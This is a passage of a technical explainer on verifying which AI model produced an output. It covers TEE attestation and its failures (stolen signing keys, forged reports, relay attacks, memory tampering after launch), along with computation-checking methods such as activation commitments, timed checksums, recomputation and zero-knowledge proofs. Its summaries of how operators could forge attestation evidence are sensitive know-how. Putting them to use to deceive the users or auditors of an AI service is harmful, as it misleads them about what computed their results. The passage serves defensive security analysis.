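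MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* is still a draft, with a comment deadline of 31 August 2026 for version 0.9.6 and a revision to follow. Invary, one of the contributors, has a commercial interest in the framework's conclusion. Its *Continuous Remote Attestation for the AI Era* promotes the company's own product as an implementation of the runtime layer. The gap in startup checks is real regardless of that interest, but the framework contains no measurements of how many attacks its repeated checks would catch or how much they would slow a model server.

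## Attacks and faults that leave the evidence looking valid

Repeated checks and late challenges both assume that the hardware signs only true reports and protects the memory those reports describe. Researchers broke both assumptions several times in 2025 and 2026. In each case below, the payment company could receive a correctly signed quote containing its own nonce and still be wrong about what produced the payment instruction.

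### A stolen signing key

An operator that has a copy of the key that signs quotes can write the payment instruction with a cheap model on an ordinary server, send the commitment C, and wait for the nonce N. It then computes D as the approved runtime would, fills in the expected measurements, and signs the quote. The nonce's freshness gives no protection, because whoever has the key can sign any nonce at any time.

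Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted such keys from Intel servers that still had Intel's fully trusted, up-to-date status. They needed control of the server's operating system and physical access to attach a device to its memory. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. They could use a key from one machine to sign false reports on any other. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered a program's signing key from inside a confidential virtual machine. In an AI service, that could be the key that signs inference receipts.

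Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement covering several generations of Xeon processors, Intel repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigation.

Attackers can sometimes steal signing keys without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, a preprint by Shen and Qin (2026), describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. AMD derives each chip's signing key from a secret seed and the firmware version, so that a key stolen from old firmware does not reveal the key for newer firmware. Shen and Qin extracted the seed, which lets an attacker sign reports for any firmware version. The attacker must control the host's software and be able to replace its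 firmware, as a server's operator normally can. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability used in the first of the attack's two steps and published a security brief.

An attacker may also obtain a false report without stealing a key. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) present Fabricked, an attack that misleads AMD's security processor while the system starts. It lets a malicious host access protected memory and forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack needs no physical access, and the researchers say it succeeds every time. AMD has fixed the flaw, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the new firmware, released on 26 November 2025 for the EPYC 9005 series, and the minimum version number that a verifier should look for.

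### An answer from another machine

*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a relay attack in which a compromised program forwards the verifier's request to a legitimate machine and presents that machine's evidence as its own. The signature and measurements are genuine, but they describe the legitimate machine rather than the one running the compromised program.

The damage depends on what the quote covers. If it contains only the nonce, the operator can generate the payment instruction with any model and forward the challenge to an approved server that never saw the request. Including D in the quote prevents this, as long as the approved runtime signs only its own model's text and the company checks the session key.

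If the company skips the session-key check, a relay can expose the request even when the answer is correct. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who reads the client's data and passes it to the genuine service, so everything seems to work. Their remedy is to attest the temporary key that the server creates for each connection and hold back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds.

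Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a relay on AI hardware by presenting evidence from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own. They also ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without any hardware protection. Both used dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software in TDX. The GPU evidence was genuine, but the researchers could forge the CPU evidence that should have tied the GPU to the same machine.

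Weak connection protocols can also allow relays. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) cites CVE-2026-33697, a high-severity vulnerability in protocols that attest a machine while setting up an encrypted connection. It lets an attacker reuse data from one attested connection in another. Sakurai argues that if the quote covers the server's certificate as well as a nonce, the attacker also needs a stolen private key. Sakurai expects protocols that attest after the connection is set up to prevent the attack too.

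A strict time limit would not reliably expose a relay. A signal takes about 10 ms to travel 1,000 kilometres and back through optical fibre, which is often far less than the time needed to produce the evidence. A relay within the same building would add even less delay.

### Memory changed after launch

A launch measurement does not change when the virtual machine's memory changes later. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found in *StackWarp* that an attacker can break the integrity of SEV-SNP virtual machines if the processor has simultaneous multithreading (two threads sharing a core) enabled. The attacker needs privileged control of the host, but no physical access. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports that the attack can give the host kernel-level control inside the virtual machine. An operator could then make the runtime commit to text that its model never generated.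 AMD released processor updates in July and October 2025.

The Battering RAM attack requires physical access and affects DDR4 servers that use SEV-SNP or Intel SGX, an older technology that isolates single programs. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attackers' device behaves normally until they switch it on, and then they can corrupt protected memory or replay its old contents. A machine could therefore pass every check at startup and still be attacked later.

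AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to a report by several of the same researchers, that it plans no mitigation for physical attacks of this type. Intel also considers them out of scope, but says an optional integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors can provide additional protection.

A news summary in The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* describes DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026 that works on TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP. The attacker needs control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device that costs less than $200 to build. The attack prevents some new data from reaching memory, so the processor reads old data as if they were current. This could also undermine a runtime measurement, because a program that hashes memory to answer a challenge may read old contents.

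Even a reliable new measurement leaves the check-to-use gap, since the operator can restore the approved contents before the challenge arrives.

### A flaw in approved software

A measurement identifies the code, including any bugs in it. For example, a quote from a server with Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug could have matched the reference values for the release.

AMD (2026) disclosed several firmware flaws in its EPYC platforms in February, after audits by its own staff and outsiders. One flaw could let a privileged attacker switch on a debugging interface in the chip and potentially read or change data. AMD fixed them in firmware updates, but a verifier that still accepts the old versions will approve an affected machine.

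Some risks depend on which features the operator has turned on. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model inside TDX to issue signed credentials, such as one stating that a customer knows a lot about espresso machines. Because of a published attack, its verifiers must reject any machine with live migration enabled, a feature that moves a running virtual machine to another host.

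After someone finds a flaw, the company can withdraw the reference value and search its stored quotes for payments that the flawed version prepared, but the search won't show which of those payments were wrong. An inference receipt also remains valid even if the environment that issued it was compromised only briefly, a weakness that Breckenridge and colleagues point out in credentials.

### When the operator owns the building

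Excluding physical attacks, as the manufacturers do, makes sense for a customer who rents a server from a large cloud company. The customer trusts the company to guard its buildings and wants protection from other tenants, intruders and individual administrators.

Relying on the operator for physical security makes much less sense when the operator is the party being checked. Chuang and colleagues note that server hardware depends on the operator in this way, even though many applications use it precisely to avoid trusting the operator. A model provider with its own data centre may have a motive to substitute a cheaper model, and it has full control of the software and unlimited unsupervised access to the machines. A $1,000 device is a trivial expense for such a provider, particularly because one stolen key can sign quotes for many unprotected servers.

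A provider may still decide that the risk of exposure is too great, since employees would have to take part. That gives the company some reassurance, but the reassurance comes from the provider's reputation, not the quote. The evidence is stronger if the provider rents its servers from an independent cloud company, because a physical attack would then need the cloud company's help or a failure of its security.

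### Defences and their limits

A manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, so that verifiers reject its quotes. But somebody has to discover the theft first, and a forged quote looks the same as a real one. Sakurai warns that manufacturers may take time to act after a report. Even after revocation, the company cannot be sure about earlier payments, because the thief may have had the key for months. Installing newer firmware on a Milan chip with a stolen seed does not restore trust, because the attacker can compute the new key as well, so the verifier would have to reject the chip itself.

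Firmware updates work well against attacks such as StackWarp and Fabricked if the verifier requires the fixed version, but they can be slow to arrive. *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, an older survey of six SGX vulnerabilities, found that computer makers took almost two months to release updates. A more recent example is Mior, an attack on SEV-SNP that can change a virtual machine's memory and fake its signed report. When The Hacker News covered it on 13 November 2026, AMD had listed one firmware fix dated 12 August but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December. A verifier that required both in November would have had to reject every affected machine.

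Updates cannot fix every fault. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. However, a manufacturer may still act on an attack it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that requires physical access, for which the company supplies fixes as an extra precaution.

Evidence of where a machine is or who runs it addresses physical attacks more directly. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the machine's identifier in the statement with the one in the attestation evidence. Sakurai proposes a similar certificate that works with Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about 5 ms to verification on Intel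 machines. The manufacturer's certificate ties a signing key to one chip, so a key stolen from a machine outside the approved group would fail this check even though its signatures are valid.

These statements establish who is responsible for the machine, but not whether anyone has opened it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. If the model provider also owns the machine, a valid statement only confirms that the company is relying on the party it wants to check. The information may also be out of date, for example if the owner has sold the machine. Bronk and colleagues recommend short validity periods because their format has no built-in way to revoke a statement, but Intel's tool defaults to five years.

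A tamper-evident enclosure could show whether somebody has opened a server to attach a device. An ordinary quote does not include the condition of the seal, so an independent person must inspect it or a separate sensor must send signed readings. Legitimate repairs also break seals. According to Sakurai, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which keeps a shared register of machines and their locations, uses tamper-evident radio tags and visits by members, among other checks, and adds a machine only after a majority vote. These measures are expensive and do not protect against software attacks such as the one on Milan.

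Using hardware from more than one manufacturer helps only if an attacker has to defeat each of them separately. Pairing an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU doesn't ensure this, because Chuang and colleagues only had to forge the Intel evidence and borrow the NVIDIA evidence. The company could instead request the same payment instruction from an Intel server and an AMD server and compare the results. That would roughly double the computation, and honest servers may disagree because of rounding. DDRop also works against both manufacturers' hardware, and one operator could own both servers.

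The table lists each failure with the conclusion that the company can no longer draw.

| Failure | Inference it breaks | Would a late challenge help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone extracts the signing key | A valid signature came from protected hardware | No. The thief can sign the new nonce |
| An attacker makes the hardware sign a false report | The signed measurements are true | No. The verifier has to require fixed firmware, if it exists |
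| An operator relays the challenge | The machine that answered produced the output | Not by itself. The quote must also cover the output and the session key |
| An attacker changes memory after launch | The software that started is still running unchanged | Only if the machine takes a new, reliable measurement of the affected memory before the attacker restores it |
| Approved software has a flaw | Approved software behaves as its auditors expect | Only if someone has found the flaw and the verifier has withdrawn the reference value. Rechecking a stored quote would work equally well |

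## Checking the computation instead of the machine

All these failures affect evidence about the machine. The company could instead check the model's arithmetic. A language model computes its output through a known sequence of multiplications, additions and simple functions, and anyone with the weights and the input can check whether each step is correct. If the steps behind the payment instruction are correct, it matters much less who owns the server or what is attached to its memory.

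### Committing to the intermediate values

As a model processes a prompt, it computes a huge number of intermediate values, called activations. In a simple network, each one comes from activations in the previous layer:

a_j = φ(Σ_i w_ij a_i)

Here the w_ij are weights and φ is a simple non-linear function. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use this to check a server without repeating all its work:

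1. After training, a trusted party publishes a commitment to the weights, in the form of a hash tree.
2. The server runs the model and sends the client the output with a similar commitment to all the activations.
3. The client sends a random challenge.
4. The challenge selects a path through the network, which starts at one value in the output layer, continues to one of the values that feed into it, and so on back to the input. The server reveals the values on the path, everything that feeds into them and the weights involved, along with the hashes that tie them to the commitments.
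5. The client recomputes each value on the path and rejects the output if any of them is wrong.

The client checks a whole path because two similar models often have nearly the same activations in their early layers. A single value picked at random could easily pass even if the final output came from the wrong model.

The order of commitment and challenge matters much more here than in a late challenge to a machine, because a server that knew the path before committing could compute the few values on it correctly and invent the rest.

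### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a fraction f of all the checks the client could make would fail. A randomly chosen check then passes with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all pass with probability (1 − f)^k. The probability of detecting the fault is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^k.

| Fraction of checks that would fail | Detection with 100 checks | Checks needed for 99% detection |
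|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | 44 |
| 1% | 63% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4,603 |

To save a message, a designer might let the server derive the challenge from a hash of its own commitment. With f = 1% and 100 checks, a dishonest server would pass 37% of the time. It could keep changing some unimportant value and committing again until it passed, which would take fewer than three attempts on average. If the client sends one live challenge per output, the server gets only one attempt.

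The formula is less reassuring than it looks, because f counts failed checks, not wrong values. If a server changes one activation and computes everything after it correctly from the changed value, thousands of later activations can be wrong but only one check would fail. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that a single path detects such a change with probability at most 1/N, where N is the number of values in the widest layer. For a layer of 4,096 values, the client would need about 18,900 paths for 99% detection. If each path needed its own 3.4-megabyte proof, the proofs would total 64 gigabytes, more than four times the size of the 7-billion-parameter model they tested.

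Anchuri and colleagues therefore make a narrower main claim, that the method detects a server that simply runs a different model. They compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with its base version and found measurable differences in every part of the network, with the largest near the output. They also tried to forge activations for the chat model by numerical optimisation. In about 3.5 million path checks, the forged values were never close to correct. They say it is still an open problem whether the method can resist every possible forgery for a language model.

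The method takes very little time. On a consumer GPU, committing to the activations took 5.8 ms, and the client's check took 12.44 ms. Because of rounding, the client has to allow enough tolerance to accept honest servers, but not so much that it helps a forger.

The company does not have to sample if it can use two servers and at least one is honest. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol in which the client repeatedly narrows down where the two servers' computations diverge, then checks that step itself. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. However, the honest server's values would have to be exactly reproducible, which usually requires identical hardware and software.

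### A checksum with a time limit

A time limit can provide evidence about a GPU that has no signing key. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, used one to check NVIDIA's A100. A verifier on the same computer sends a random challenge and starts a timer. A program on the GPU computes a checksum over its own code, reading the code in an order that depends on the challenge. The verifier accepts the checksum if it is correct and arrives in time.

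An attacker who alters the program could keep a clean copy and redirect every read to it, but the redirection needs extra instructions. The checksum program is designed to keep the whole GPU busy, so those instructions should slow the checksum down.

In the tests, an honest run took 494.1 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 ms. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 496.4 ms, which wrongly rejects about one honest run in 200. When they added one do-nothing instruction to the program's main loop, the fastest run took 496.6 ms, just over the limit.

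That result comes from a version without self-modifying code, but the design needs self-modifying code to stop an attacker from running one copy of the program while checksumming another. With self-modifying code, the program used only 75% of the GPU's peak capacity, which leaves room for an attacker's instructions. Another variant used all of the capacity, but the verifier's CPU needed between 8 and 39 minutes to compute the expected answer.

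If the checksum works as intended, the time limit rules out altered checksum code, a second program competing for the GPU, and a relay to a distant machine. It also rests on several assumptions:

- The verifier knows the GPU's exact model, memory layout and clock speed.
- Nobody can write a faster version of the program.
- The operator has no faster GPU within reach.

A company that runs a data centre would find the last assumption hard to accept. With a margin of 2.3 ms above the average, even an identical GPU in the next rack could answer in time. Ivanov and colleagues suggest tuning the program so that the margin is smaller than the network delay, but the delay between neighbouring machines is so short that this is hard to do.

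A remote company using SAGE still has to rely on hardware signatures. The verifier runs in an Intel SGX enclave next to the GPU, so the company has to trust the enclave's signed quote, and attackers have extracted the keys used to sign such quotes. SAGE's security also depends on the GPU's driver and runtime software being trustworthy.

The bigger problem for a late challenge is that the checksum covers about half a megabyte of code and filler, not the model's weights. After a correct answer, the checksum program hashes the user's program and starts it directly, so nobody can replace it between the check and the run. This protects a computation that is about to start, but a checksum run after the payment instruction would reflect the GPU's state at that later moment. It would also interrupt other customers' requests for half a second.

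### Timing a larger memory

This kind of check can be slow for much larger memories. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025) reports that a timed challenge over 4 gigabytes takes about 30 minutes on one core of a small computer. At that rate, 140 gigabytes would take about 17.5 hours. The paper's solution is to check a small, fast memory first, then have the verified code there hash the rest.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, use a GPU's fast memory instead. They put 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100 and later sent fresh nonces, which the GPU had to hash with that data. Replies were more than 350 ms slower when the data was in the host computer's memory, a gap large enough to detect over a network. The method needs no trusted hardware.

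However, its purpose is nearly the opposite of what the payment company wants. Monfared and colleagues aim to detect a GPU that is secretly running a large model, which is possible because the model would push the test data out of memory. A server that is supposed to run a model needs that space for the weights. A designer could perhaps use the weights as the test data. A fast, correct reply would then show that the weights were in GPU memory at the time of the challenge, but not that the GPU had used them for the payment instruction.

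Monfared and colleagues give no false-alarm or missed-detection rates. They also describe a fingerprint, based on rounding errors, that identifies the model of GPU but cannot distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

In both experiments, the verifier has to time the reply. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) instead proposes a certificate that contains hashes of recorded timings and that people can check later without a GPU. They can confirm that its summary supports the claim, but they have to trust whoever recorded the timings.

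### Running the model again

The company could also give the same prompt to a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. However, because of rounding, even unaltered copies often give different answers. *DiFR* cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with random sampling off, and produced 80 different outputs.

The *DiFR* method avoids this by checking the provider's finished answer instead of generating a new one. The verifier feeds the prompt and the answer into the model together, and in one pass the model computes a score for every possible token at each position, given the provider's actual preceding text. A small difference at the tenth token therefore does not affect the comparison at the eleventh. This also takes less compute time than generating an answer, because the model can process existing tokens three to five times as fast as it can generate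 new ones.

Random sampling needs one more step. Many inference programs add random noise to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total:

total_i = score_i + T × noise_i

T is the temperature, and a seed determines the noise. A verifier with the same seed can reproduce the noise, and more than 98% of the tokens then match exactly. Where the tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the total for its own choice. Rounding is a likely explanation if the totals are 7.30 and 7.31, but something is probably wrong if they are 4.10 and 7.31.

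The company should choose the seed when it sends the request, or derive it from the first nonce, N1. An operator who chooses the seed could try many until the approved model produces the answer the operator wants. A nonce sent after the output can't prevent this, because the model has already sampled its tokens.

*DiFR* runs its tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. It also tests a second method, in which the provider sends a compressed fingerprint of the activations. The results below allow for false alarms in 1% of honest batches.

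| Fault | Tokens needed, using the text alone | Tokens needed, using activation fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights reduced to 4 bits | About 300 | 2 to 4 |
| Attention cache reduced to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4 to 20 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand; unreliable for one model when honest GPUs vary | Cannot detect it |

Batches run with 4-bit weights were separated almost perfectly from honest ones, scoring over 0.999 where 1 is perfect. The exception in the last row is the 30-billion-parameter model, whose honest results varied more between GPU types. A different way of combining the scores improved detection of small faults for that model. *DiFR* doesn't test speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

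A payment instruction might contain 50 tokens, far too few to reveal from the text alone that a quantized copy wrote it. That may not matter much to the company if the copy wrote exactly what the approved model would have written, since the instruction is just as good. If the copy changed the amount or the account number, the totals should differ noticeably at those few tokens, unless the alternatives were nearly tied under the approved model. For a single payment, it therefore makes sense to check the important tokens individually as well as the average.

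Activation fingerprints need far fewer tokens, but they don't prove that the approved model chose the words. A provider can write any text it likes, run the approved model over the finished text, and send correct fingerprints. The same objection applies to the commitments of Anchuri and colleagues unless the client also checks how the server selected each token. The provider would still have to run the approved model once, which removes part of the saving.

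Recomputing an output requires the model's weights. These are easy to get for an open model, but for a proprietary one the company would need an auditor with a copy from the provider.

Recomputation can be exact under strict conditions. According to Sokolov, a third party reproducing an output needs the decoding settings, the random-number generator's initial state, and identical numerical software and hardware. If the GPU programs are also written so that their results do not depend on batch size, the verifier can test for equality. Most services use mixed hardware, so statistical comparison will probably remain necessary.

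### Succinct proofs of the whole computation

A succinct cryptographic proof covers every step of the computation. The provider translates the computation into a large system of equations and produces a short proof that all of them hold. If even one value has been altered, producing a valid proof is practically impossible. The verifier needs only a commitment to the weights. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret, so this could work for a proprietary model.

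The obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof. Anchuri and colleagues timed zkLLM, a proof system specialised for language models, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof, while their own commitment took 5.8 ms. The proof was only 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check.

Other published figures are higher. *DiFR* cites 2,646 seconds per token for zkTorch, a more general system, on a model of the same size. It also repeats an estimate that zkLLM would need 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model. This estimate may be too high because it counts a separate pass for each token, although one pass over the finished text computes the values for every position.

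Six and a half minutes is far too long to wait in a chat, but it could be acceptable for a payment that waits two hours for a manager's approval. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 65 minutes.

### A protected CPU that checks an unprotected GPU

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriAttn, which splits the work between a trusted CPU environment and an untrusted GPU. The GPU does the heavy arithmetic, and an Intel TDX virtual machine on the CPU checks the results.

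Checking a computation can be much faster than doing it. Suppose the GPU multiplies two matrices, A and B, and returns C. Earlier designs of this kind use Freivalds' algorithm, in which the CPU picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion for the full matrix product. In exact arithmetic, if r consists of random zeros and ones, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most one half, so ten repetitions miss fewer than one error in 1,000. Here too, the challenge has to come after the GPU returns C, because an operator that knew r beforehand could construct a wrong C that passes.

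GPUs round their results, so exact comparison fails. VeriAttn therefore has its own checks for approximate products and for the exponentials in a model's attention step. These checks let the GPU compute the whole attention step, whereas earlier designs sent large intermediate results back to the CPU. With 6,000-token prompts, VeriAttn produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as an earlier design. Chen and colleagues found that zkLLM was two orders of magnitude slower than VeriAttn. These comparisons do not show how much slower VeriAttn is than an ordinary GPU server.

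This approach could close a gap in GPU attestation. NVIDIA's report is the same whatever weights are in GPU memory, but if somebody overwrites those weights, the products no longer match the virtual machine's own values and the check fails. The company still needs a TDX quote to know that the checking program ran, so a stolen Intel key would defeat this method too.

### Comparison with a hardware quote

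The table assumes that each method works as designed and that a quote covers D, the hash that includes the nonce and the output commitment.

| Method | Which computation ran? | Which machine ran it? | When did it run? | What else was running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware quote | Only indirectly, through the measured software | A genuine chip, if the software signs only its own model's output | Signing came after the nonce; the computation may be older | Only what the measurements cover |
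| Commit-then-open | Probably the approved model, unless someone forged a few values | Not shown | Before the challenge | Not shown |
| Timed checksum (SAGE) | The checksum, then the program it started | A GPU of the expected speed, close to the verifier | Within the time limit, for the checksum | Nothing substantial during the checksum |
| Recomputation | Whether the approved model would write this text | Not shown | Not shown, apart from what the seed reveals | Not shown |
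| Succinct proof | The exact computation | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| VeriAttn | The GPU's results are correct | The CPU, through its quote; any GPU | As for a quote | As for a quote, on the CPU side only |

A succinct proof is strong evidence about the computation but weak evidence about the machine, the reverse of an attestation quote. A provider could produce an equally valid proof on borrowed hardware a week after the payment, so an auditor does not need the original server to stay on to answer a challenge.

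A seed can show that some outputs were produced after a certain time. If the company derives the seed from N1 and the model writes a long report, the sampling noise affects hundreds of word choices, so an operator could hardly have prepared matching text before N1 existed. A payment instruction offers little evidence of this kind, because the model would probably write the same words with almost any seed.

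Methods that check only the arithmetic cannot show what else happened on the server. The operator could copy the company's confidential invoices to another program and still produce a valid proof. A company that cares about confidentiality therefore still needs an attestation quote before it sends the invoices.

For the payment itself, the company could combine a late quote with recomputation, because a stolen signing key would undermine only the quote and rounding would affect only the recomputation. The company could request a quote for every payment and have an auditor recompute all the large ones and a random sample of the rest. The auditor would need the full input, seed, settings and output for each payment. Together, these usually take up far less space than the 3.4-megabyte proof for a single path.
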